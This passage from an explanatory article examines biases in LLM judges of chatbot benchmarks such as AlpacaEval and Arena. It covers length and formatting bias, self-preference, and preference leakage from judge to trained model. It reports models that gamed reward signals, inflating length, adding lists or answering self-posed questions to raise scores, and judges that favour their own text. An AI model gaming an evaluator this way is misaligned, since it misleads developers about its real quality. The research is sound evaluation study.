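The same model wrote all of these answers. Increasing their length from 146 to 708 words added about 390 Elo points on the judge's scale, and more text stopped helping beyond that. A training method that only made a model write more could therefore produce a large gain in score.

### Why preference training lengthens answers

Much of this effect comes from the training data. Hu and colleagues found that in 14 widely used preference datasets, the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward length itself.

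In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of length through the whole RLHF process. They trained reward models on three datasets and used each to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Average answer length grew from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 59 to 94 in dialogue and from 203 to 257 on technical questions. To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, they compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the gain remained on general questions, 27% in dialogue and 53% on technical questions.

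Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. Simulated raters built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting models to the starting model in 56% of comparisons on general questions and 64% in dialogue, against 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. But the raters did not simply favor longer answers. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers were longer still but won only 48% and 52%. They suggest that RLHF's penalty for drifting too far from the starting model may have steered the training towards more descriptive answers and away from repetition.

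DPO's updates similarly encourage verbosity if the preferred answers are systematically longer, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which this reward depended only weakly on length in the training data but substantially in answers written by the trained model. Checking only the training data may therefore miss the problem.

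Newer training runs show the same pattern. In *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO on human-labelled pairs lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model's by 68. For the larger model, the judge ranked the training methods exactly by answer length, so any gain in quality cannbe separated from the effect of length. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a report on a company's in-house model, DPO raised the average answer from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens and improved arena-style scores. When the developers switched to reinforcement learning with only the reward model's score, the model learned to add its own questions and answer them.

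A model's score can rise without its answers getting longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that takes length into account raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers of 1,178 tokens.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues designed AlpacaEval's length correction to estimate what the win rate would be if the candidate's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. With a fixed baseline, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the candidate on prompt x is

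q = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + ψ · γₓ),

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability.

The first term, θ, is the candidate's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline. In the length term, Δ is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and no difference, however large, counts as more than 1. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this candidate follow length. In the instruction term, γₓ measures how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and ψ measures how much the candidate's results vary with that difficulty.

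The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate γₓ for all 805 prompts from the verdicts on every model on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those values fixed and fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each candidate. A new entry then leaves the published scores of other models unchanged.
3. Set Δ to zero, which removes the length term, and average logistic(θ + ψ · γₓ) over the prompts.

Suppose that θ + ψ · γₓ is −0.5 on some prompt, φ is 1, and the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and the regression predicts a win with probability logistic(−0.5 + 0.76) = 0.56. Without the length term, the probability falls to logistic(−0.5) = 0.38.

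To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without omitting necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when told to be concise to 64.3% when told to be detailed. The correction narrowed that range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its uncorrected win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at its normal length. With the correction, the same request still raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, so some of the sensitivity remained.

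The correction also reordered the leaderboard. A Mistral-based model that Snorkel AI trained with DPO, choosing the best of 16 answers each time, had an uncorrected win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its answers were almost twice as long as those of Claude 3 Opus. With the correction, it fell to 30.0% and Claude 3 Opus rose to 40.4%. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which is consistent with their developers having exploited, deliberately or not, the judge's bias toward longer answers.

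Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and a high rank correlation is only one test of a judge.

The regression also created a new weakness. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's at about the same length. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, as it should be for mostly useless answers, but the regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%. A constant answer unrelated to the prompts has also reached a high win rate on these benchmarks.

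### When a longer answer is better

A longer answer to a medical question may be better because it contains a warning that the shorter one left out. If so, correcting for length also removes a real difference in quality from the score. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

Hu and colleagues argue that judges mostly reward information, and that length matters because longer answers usually contain more of it. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to fill its answers with broad, unrelated details, its win rate dropped far below 50%. They then wrote a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers. Twenty-five people who work with language models compared the results with the ordinary answers and chose the new ones 66.7% of the time. The uncorrected GPT-4 win rate was close to that, at 70.2%,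 while the length-controlled one was 49.4%.

Hu and colleagues conclude from such gaps that the length correction is unreliable. But the raters compared answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled win rate estimates the result at equal length. It makes more sense to compare that estimate with the raters' votes on pairs of similar length, which Hu and colleagues also collected.

| What GPT-4 Turbo was asked for | Raters, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | Raters, length-matched baseline | GPT-4 judge, length-matched baseline |
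|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

On this comparison, the corrected figures are off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points instead of 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3. In the last row, people preferred the candidate's answers even at similar length, but the corrected figure shows no advantage. One possible reason is that the regression has few equal-length comparisons to fit when nearly all of a candidate's answers are longer than the baseline's, so it can attribute to length a preference that is due to content.

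The length-matched pairs come from AdapAlpaca, the alternative that Hu and colleagues propose. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five baseline answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words, and the judge compares a candidate's answer with the baseline answer from the same band. This method needs no regression, and the judge's win rates were within about one point of the raters' in all three rows. The matching is rough, since a 390-word answer can be compared with one of 210 words. The word limits may also make the baseline answers worse. And a candidate that writes 700 words where 100 would do is compared with a baseline answer that was written to a similar length on instruction, so the comparison doesn't penalize the unnecessary words.

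Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to check how much of DPO's benefit came from length. They compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO, which had lengthened the model's answers by about 80 words. The largest version's win rate rose from 7.3% to 15.7% on AlpacaEval, and from 10.9% to 17.9% when lengths were matched. Across the three sizes, the gain with matched lengths was 68% to 84% of the AlpacaEval gain in percentage points, but only 53% to 67% in Elo, because the matched scores start from a higher level. By either measure, length explains some of the gain from DPO, but less than half.

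### What the correction leaves in place

AlpacaEval's regression has no term for formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers that contained a particular formatting feature, removed only that feature, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the two versions. A judge that ignored formatting would have chosen each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.8% and the one with a list 75.8%. Removing bold type barely changes an answer's length, so a length correction can do little to offset this preference.

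Training can amplify such preferences. Zhang and colleagues took a preference dataset without lists and added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. These pairs made up 0.7% of the data, but they raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. DPO with various reward models made Llama 3 use more bold text and lists, even when the reward model's data had contained neither. Training methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers increased this formatting further. A higher win rate after such training may come partly from formatting, whether or not the model's knowledge or safety improved.

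Later judges differ widely in how much they favor formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) compared nine ways of prompting a judge or combining its verdicts, including a plain prompt, on five models. One test used pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The bias score is the share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. That gap is large, but two people are too few to establish what readers prefer.

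Soumik measured length bias in the same way, using answers that a model had expanded to almost three times their original length without adding facts. Llama and the two Gemini models favored the longer version (scores of 0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was neutral (−0.04), and Claude slightly favored the shorter one (−0.12). All five usually recognized when a longer answer was more complete.

None of the nine strategies reduced length bias in every judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's Markdown bias from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, so most of the bias remained. The most successful strategy combined step-by-step reasoning with a scoring rubric and showed the judge the answers in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% but left GPT-4o's almost unchanged, going from 65.0% to 65.7%.

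*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, suggests that GPT-4o is less neutral about length and format. The researchers examined 1,830 cases in which models' verdicts conflicted with human ones to find features that might mislead a judge. They then added one feature at a time to answers and counted how often the verdict changed. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases when they rewrote an answer as a comprehensive list and in 36.6% when they changed its length. A regression that removes the features' estimated effects, much like AlpacaEval's length correction, fixed only about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias.

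These results may be compatible with Soumik's. His score subtracts verdicts in one direction from those in the other, so a judge can change many verdicts and still score near zero. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list may also change what it covers. Some verdicts would change on a second run anyway. After subtracting those, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) finds that GPT-4o changes 8.7 verdicts in 100, averaged over twelve kinds of bias. The median for judges released in 2026 is 9.7, so newer models still have the problem.

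### Human voters respond to style too

AlpacaEval's developers originally did not correct for length because the people in their data also preferred longer answers. They began correcting for it when models on the leaderboard started to benefit from length in ways that human raters would probably not have rewarded.

Arena has had to deal with the same issue in its users' votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* adds four style terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. It divides the length difference by the combined length of both answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

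Length had by far the largest effect on votes, and the formatting features had much smaller effects. When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose considerably.

GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless seems to give length more weight than people do. In the data Zhang and colleagues examined, the answers GPT-4 preferred on AlpacaEval were on average 36% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20% for Arena's human votes. The prompts and models differed, so this is only a rough comparison. The correlation of 0.98 also suggests that GPT-4 gives length more weight. Dubois and colleagues measured it against Arena votes, which also favoured longer answers, so removing the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts would hardly have brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Arena's if people had cared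 about length as much as GPT-4 did.

Arena's adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang give the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps may make an answer both longer and more likely to be right. A regression on past votes can't separate the effect of length from that of correctness, and the three suggest randomized trials to measure the effects of length and formatting alone.

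## Whether GPT-4 favours its own text

Zheng and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 verdicts on the same six models to check whether GPT-4 favoured its own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it was the judge than when people were. Claude-v1 gave itself a win rate 25% higher than people did, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the data were too limited and the differences too small for Zheng and colleagues to tell whether the judges really favoured themselves. A controlled test would have required rewriting answers in another model's style without changing their quality, which they considered too difficult.

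Part of the 10% may come from random errors by the human raters. Such errors pull every win rate towards 50%, and people's choices varied more than GPT-4's in AlpacaEval's data. Suppose that GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, gave the better answer in 80% of its comparisons. Human raters who picked the worse answer 15% of the time would give it a win rate of 71%, and a GPT-4 judge that did so 5% of the time would give it 77%. GPT-4 would then seem to favour itself by six points, though the gap would come only from the difference in error rates.

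### Separating bias from quality

Self-preference is the rate at which a judge chooses its own answers minus the rate that their quality justifies. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this as

bias = S − Q,

where S is the average probability that the judge chooses its own answer over another model's, and Q is the share of those comparisons that its answer deserves to win. Family preference is the same tendency towards models from the judge's own developer or lineage.

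How often a judge chooses its own answers can't show bias by itself, and neither can the gap between its scores for itself and for others. If a model's answers are better 75% of the time and it chooses them 75% of the time, it picks itself three times as often as its rival but has no bias. A weaker model that chooses its own answers 45% of the time when they are better only 30% of the time has a bias of 15 points, although it usually prefers the rival. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found raw gaps in both directions among ten recent judges. GPT-5.5 scored its own output 0.86 points above that of other models, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points below. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

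Even after subtracting Q, a judge that makes random mistakes can look biased. If a model's answers deserve to win 30% of comparisons and it judges wrongly 20% of the time, it will pick its own answers in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of them. That looks like a bias of eight points, but the model would have made the same mistakes about anybody's answers.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka et al., 2024) used a measure that avoids this problem. The measure is how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer its own answer, minus how often it agrees when they prefer the other model's answer. Random mistakes lower both rates equally and cancel out. GPT-4 showed a strong bias towards its own answers on this measure. However, the measure treats the human labels as the truth, and a strong model may win by wider margins than it loses by, which would make its wins easier to agree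 with.

### Recognition or familiarity

One explanation for self-preference is that the judge recognizes its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on summaries of news articles. They showed each model its own summary beside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All three models found human-written summaries the easiest to tell from their own, so GPT-4 may recognize its own text less often on a benchmark that contains only models' answers. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost always denied having written it, even when it had.

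Panickssery and colleagues collected 900 human comparisons to find out how much the quality of GPT-4's summaries justified its preference for them. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 favoured its own summaries considerably more strongly than people did. Individual votes are noisy, so the human figures may understate the real difference in quality, but this is better evidence of self-preference than the MT-Bench study had.

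Their evidence that recognition causes the preference is weaker. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. But training on recognition also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could move both scores away from the midpoint together. The researchers say that the correlation does not prove causation, and they did not fine-tune GPT-4.

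The researchers tested GPT-4 differently, by labelling the two summaries with their sources and then swapping the labels. On one of the two datasets, the swap led GPT-4 to prefer the summary that carried its own name, even though another source had written it. On the other dataset, the swap made no clear difference. AlpacaEval's judge sees no names, so it would have to recognize its own text from the writing alone.

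The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* has a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to recognise its own text. If one copy of a model answers a multiple-choice question and a second copy marks it, the second copy in effect answers the question again and compares the two answers. Two copies of one model agree more often than two different models do, so the second copy will mark the first copy's answer as correct more often than it would a different model's. The same would happen if a person marked their own exam without knowing whose it was.

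Wataoka and colleagues propose that model judges favour familiar text. A language model tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers usually have low perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. The researchers compared model and human verdicts on texts of different perplexity. The models favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, whether or not the judging model had written it. On this account, a model favours its own answers because they are predictable, and it would favour similar text by another writer just as much.

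Other experiments suggest that surface features matter. *Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that judges became more accurate after small changes to the wording of answers to reading-comprehension questions, though not every kind of change helped. This result fits either explanation, because rewording makes a text both harder to recognize and less familiar. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training affect the size of the bias.

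Which explanation is right affects which benchmark comparisons are biased. If GPT-4 favours only text that it recognizes as its own, the bias affects only comparisons that include GPT-4's answers. If it favours any text that is predictable to it, the bias also affects comparisons between two other models when one of them writes more like GPT-4.

### How much of the preference is deserved

Questions with known answers let researchers measure quality without human raters. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. The models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, usually correctly. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B, a large Alibaba model, chose its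 own, that choice was correct 96.57% of the time. For the strongest models, the corresponding figures in the other two subjects were between 81% and 89%.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against another model's right one, it preferred its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in factual knowledge. Stronger models faced this situation less often than weaker ones, but chose their own wrong answer more often when they did. Chen and colleagues reduced these errors by having the judge write a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. AlpacaEval 2's default setup doesn't let the judge do this.

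The 86% may not show favouritism, because a model that has misunderstood a problem will probably misjudge other solutions to it too. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues took each question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and found another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. They then measured how often the judge preferred each of the two to the reference, and counted only the excess for its own answer as self-preference.

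They applied this control to four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. They also report a figure of 89.6%, which they describe in the abstract as the share of self-preference that the surviving results cover, but in the introduction as the share that the judge's uncertainty explains. These descriptions conflict, so the results for individual judges are a better guide. These are some of the results for AlpacaEval's prompts, where three other language models decided which answer was inferior.

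| Judge | How often it chose its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

The smallest Qwen model was close to guessing and showed no bias after the control. The larger ones chose their own inferior answers less often, but a larger share of those choices was specific to their own text. This suggests that a strong judge such as GPT-4 could still be biased after the control. However, the pattern could also arise without bias, because the control matches answers by whether they lost to the reference answer, not by how badly. A strong model's losing answers are probably better than those of most other models, so a fair judge would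 also choose them more often.

The opposing case therefore removes much, but not all, of the evidence for self-preference. Part of the benchmark's problem also remains, because if GPT-4 picks its own wrong answer because it misinterpreted the question, the candidate with the right answer still loses the comparison.

### Recent measurements

The main finding of *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 30 September 2026) is that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. This is a relative increase, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, a judge with this bias would choose its own in 68%. The increase can't be the same for all models, because a model that people chose 60% of the time would have to choose itself 102% of the time. The comparison also includes differences in taste unrelated to authorship. A judge that likes long answers more than people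 do, and also writes them, will choose its own answers more often than people do even if it ignores who wrote them.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model to separate self-preference from quality. The model estimates how a judge's scores for its own answers differ from its scores for other models' answers, after accounting for quality as rated by independent raters. It also allows for differences in how judges and people use the rating scale, since a judge can score generously without favouring itself. The data cover more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers, with expert human ratings and scores from nine judges. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the judges that systematically scored their own answers too high. This is the most relevant recent result for GPT-4, because GPT-4o belongs to the same family and the comparison accounts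 for quality.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers out of ten. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average grades were within a quarter of a point of each other. People who checked deliberately difficult cases agreed with this classification 79.8% of the time.

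Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of cases. To estimate what an unbiased judge would do, Yang and colleagues had the same model compare pairs of other models' answers and counted how often it chose one designated answer both times. The result was 43.4%, so they put its self-preference at 30.7 points, the highest of the 20 models. The lowest was Claude Sonnet 4.5's, at −22.9 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were near zero. A score near zero doesn't always mean the judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.1 because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, whichever model had written it.

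Subtracting the baseline rate doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Among other models' answers, the designated answer is shorter as often as it is longer, so a preference for length cancels out. It doesn't cancel out in the first set of comparisons if the judge's own answers are usually longer. The study measured how widely self-preference varies across 20 models, but none was a GPT model, so it doesn't show where GPT-4 would fall.

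Two studies from November 2026 also reached different results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference, but it tested only one model on its own summaries and acknowledges that it could not have detected an effect smaller than the ordinary disagreements between judges.

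GPT-4o-mini rated summaries by Qwen3-235B 13.4 to 15.5 points above the judges' consensus, while GPT-OSS-120b, an open model also from OpenAI, rated them 10.2 to 14.7 points below it. A judge can therefore favour another company's model by more than the 10% that first raised suspicions that GPT-4 favours its own text.

### Family preference

In the analysis by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave inflated scores to other models from their own families. This would be expected if judges score familiar text higher, because models from one developer often share training data and style. Similarity may matter more than a shared developer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of judges, cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

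Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters judge the same stories. The judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. Stories are a narrow test, and this preference may well be larger for the formatted, informative answers typical of AlpacaEval.

A judge's preference for its own model family matters particularly in the first version of Arena-Hard, where the judge is GPT-4 Turbo and the baseline is an older GPT-4 model. That preference would help the baseline, but when GPT-4 Turbo is also the candidate, its self-preference helps the candidate.

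### One model as judge and baseline

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares every candidate's answers with its own. Self-preference therefore probably lowers most candidates' win rates. The effect may be smaller for a model that writes like GPT-4, because its answers are also familiar to the judge.

A simple model shows what follows. Suppose that the judge's preference for its own text multiplies the baseline's odds of winning by a factor k, and that a candidate gets part of the same advantage depending on how closely it writes like GPT-4. Let r be that resemblance, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the candidate deserves a win rate of q, its measured win rate w is given by

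w / (1 − w) = q / (1 − q) × k^(r − 1).

The table uses k = 1.5, which turns an even contest into a 40% win rate for the candidate. This value illustrates a ten-point bias and is not an estimate for GPT-4 Turbo.

| Deserved win rate | No resemblance to GPT-4 | Half resemblance | Complete resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
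| 70% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 70.0% |

If no candidate resembled GPT-4, self-preference would lower all the scores and leave their order unchanged. But if some candidates wrote more like GPT-4 than others, a weaker model could rank above a stronger one. For example, a candidate that would win 32% under an unbiased judge but writes nothing like GPT-4 would score 23.9%, while one that would win 28% and writes just like GPT-4 would score 28.0%.

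The same thing can happen to a single model during training. If a method moves a model's style halfway towards GPT-4's without improving its answers, a model whose win rate would be 30% without the judge's bias rises from a measured 22.2% to 25.9%. This 3.7-point gain is more than twice the standard error of either score, and a paper could easily report it as better alignment. Training on GPT-4's answers is an obvious way to produce such a shift in style.

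AlpacaEval's length correction can remove only the part of this effect that comes from length. Any preference for GPT-4's own wording ends up in the regression's general term, θ, and so stays in the score.

Data from Xu and colleagues give some idea of how large any self-preference could be. Even after the length correction, GPT-4 Turbo's lead over the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was about 71 Elo points larger in its own verdicts than in Arena's ratings. A k of 1.5 would produce about the same difference, but formatting and the different prompts could also explain it.

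Choosing another model as the baseline would make the scores look less strict but would not correct the ranking. With a baseline that does not resemble GPT-4, the candidate that deserves 32% would get 32%, but the GPT-4-like candidate that deserves 28% would get 36.8%. The weaker model would still rank first because the judge would still favour text that resembles GPT-4's.

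## Training on GPT-4's output and grading with GPT-4

Training a model on GPT-4's output can make it write like GPT-4. If its developers then use GPT-4 to choose between versions of the model and to grade the final one, GPT-4's preferences shape both the model and its score. A judge can give inflated scores to a model whose training data came from the judge itself or a related model, an effect called preference leakage.

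### How the judge's taste enters the candidate

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the standard dataset of GPT-4's preferences. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4. GPT-4 scored all 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It saw the four answers to an instruction together and gave a reason for each score. The scores yield about 340,000 pairs of a better and a worse answer.

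GPT-4 influences such data through both its answers and its labels. Four models drawn from a pool of 17 answered each instruction, so GPT-4 answered roughly a quarter of them. A model that learns to imitate those answers picks up their length, layout, phrasing and mistakes along with their content. A label contains much less information, since it shows only which of two answers GPT-4 preferred, but over hundreds of thousands of pairs a reward model can learn whatever GPT-4 consistently rewards. Cui and colleagues included weak and strong models from the same series so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad answers. This helps prevent accidental links between style and quality, but it doesn't correct for GPT-4 favoring a style when it scores.

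Training can then amplify these patterns, as Zhang and colleagues found with lists and bold text. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores and three datasets of human preferences. They used the reward model to train UltraLM-13B, a LLaMA-based model, with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF.

Developers also usually train several versions of a model with different settings. If they keep the one with the best GPT-4 win rate, the judge's preferences affect the candidate even when people supplied every training label. Choosing among 16 versions adds at most four bits of information, compared with up to one bit for every labelled pair, but it selects directly for the win rate that a paper reports. It also favours lucky results. If ten versions are equally good and each win rate has an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the highest of the ten will be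 about 2.5 points too high on average. Testing the chosen version on new prompts removes this luck, but not an advantage from writing in a style the judge scores highly.

In the last step, GPT-4 grades the model. Cui and colleagues used AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks whose prompts came from collections that had also supplied training instructions. UltraLM-13B's average win rate rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, while its average score on standard tests with answer keys rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%. This contrast doesn't prove that the win rate was inflated, because those tests mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, which preference training usually changes little.

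### AlpacaFarm

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) deliberately used language models both to label the training data and to grade the results. They wanted to know whether researchers could develop training methods with simulated raters and then use them with real human feedback.

AlpacaFarm simulated human raters with 13 combinations of a model and a prompt, five using GPT-4, four using ChatGPT and four using text-davinci-003. One GPT-4 prompt asked for longer answers and another for shorter ones, to imitate differences between people. For training, AlpacaFarm also flipped a quarter of the labels at random. For evaluation, it used the same 13 raters without the flips and compared models against text-davinci-003. The simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, while a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time.

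Dubois and colleagues started with LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They trained it further with several methods, once on simulated preferences and once on human preferences over 10,000 instructions. Simulated raters graded the first set of models, and people graded the second. The table gives each method's gain over the starting model in percentage points. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own highest-reward answers, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each pair.

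| Method | Simulated labels, simulated judges | Human labels, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best of 1,024 answers | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The methods are in the same order in both columns. Across all the systems in the study, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, but that figure includes models such as GPT-4 and untuned LLaMA, which are easy to rank. Among the six models the team trained itself, the correlation was 0.94, with one adjacent pair swapped. This is good evidence that the simulation can help choose between methods, though six models is a small sample.

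A second test used human raters to judge models trained on simulated labels. PPO trained on the noisy simulated labels had a human win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model. The simulated judges' scores had shown a ten-point gain from the same kind of training, so they could rank the methods correctly and still show an improvement that people did not see.

When Dubois and colleagues instead trained on consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, PPO reached a 50% win rate with human raters, compared with 55% when trained on human labels. GPT-4's labels therefore produced about half as much improvement as human labels.

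### Over-optimising a preference signal

A reward model only approximates the preferences it learned from. If training optimises too hard for reward, the model being trained starts to exploit errors in that approximation. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and its usual sign is a win rate that rises and then falls while the reward keeps rising.

Dubois and colleagues saw this pattern when people both labelled the training data and judged the models, and again with the 13 simulated raters and noisy labels. It disappeared when a single GPT-4 prompt was used for both tasks. Win rates under GPT-4's grading kept rising, and choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO. With human labels and human judges, PPO was better, and choosing from 1,024 answers did no better than choosing from 16 (win rates of 50.7% and 51%, respectively).

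The researchers attribute the difference mainly to noise. Human raters often disagree with each other and with themselves, so a reward model trained on their labels has more errors to exploit. When the researchers randomly flipped labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, over-optimisation returned. The lowest flip rate they tried that had this effect was 25%. The experiment doesn't show how people would have judged each of the models trained on GPT-4's labels, so we can't tell whether their quality declined. But it does show that developers who tune with both GPT-4 labels and GPT-4 verdicts can be misled about how far to push training with human feedback. For PPO, the penalty the researchers chose for drifting from the starting model was ten times as high with human preferences as with simulated ones, partly because the rewards were on different scales.

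Dubois and colleagues also found that the simulated raters preferred answers from their own underlying model. They controlled for this by using the same training data for every method they compared. A public leaderboard cannot do this because its entrants are trained on different data.

### Measuring preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, measured what happens when candidates learn from different models. They distinguish three relations between the model that generated the training data and the judge:

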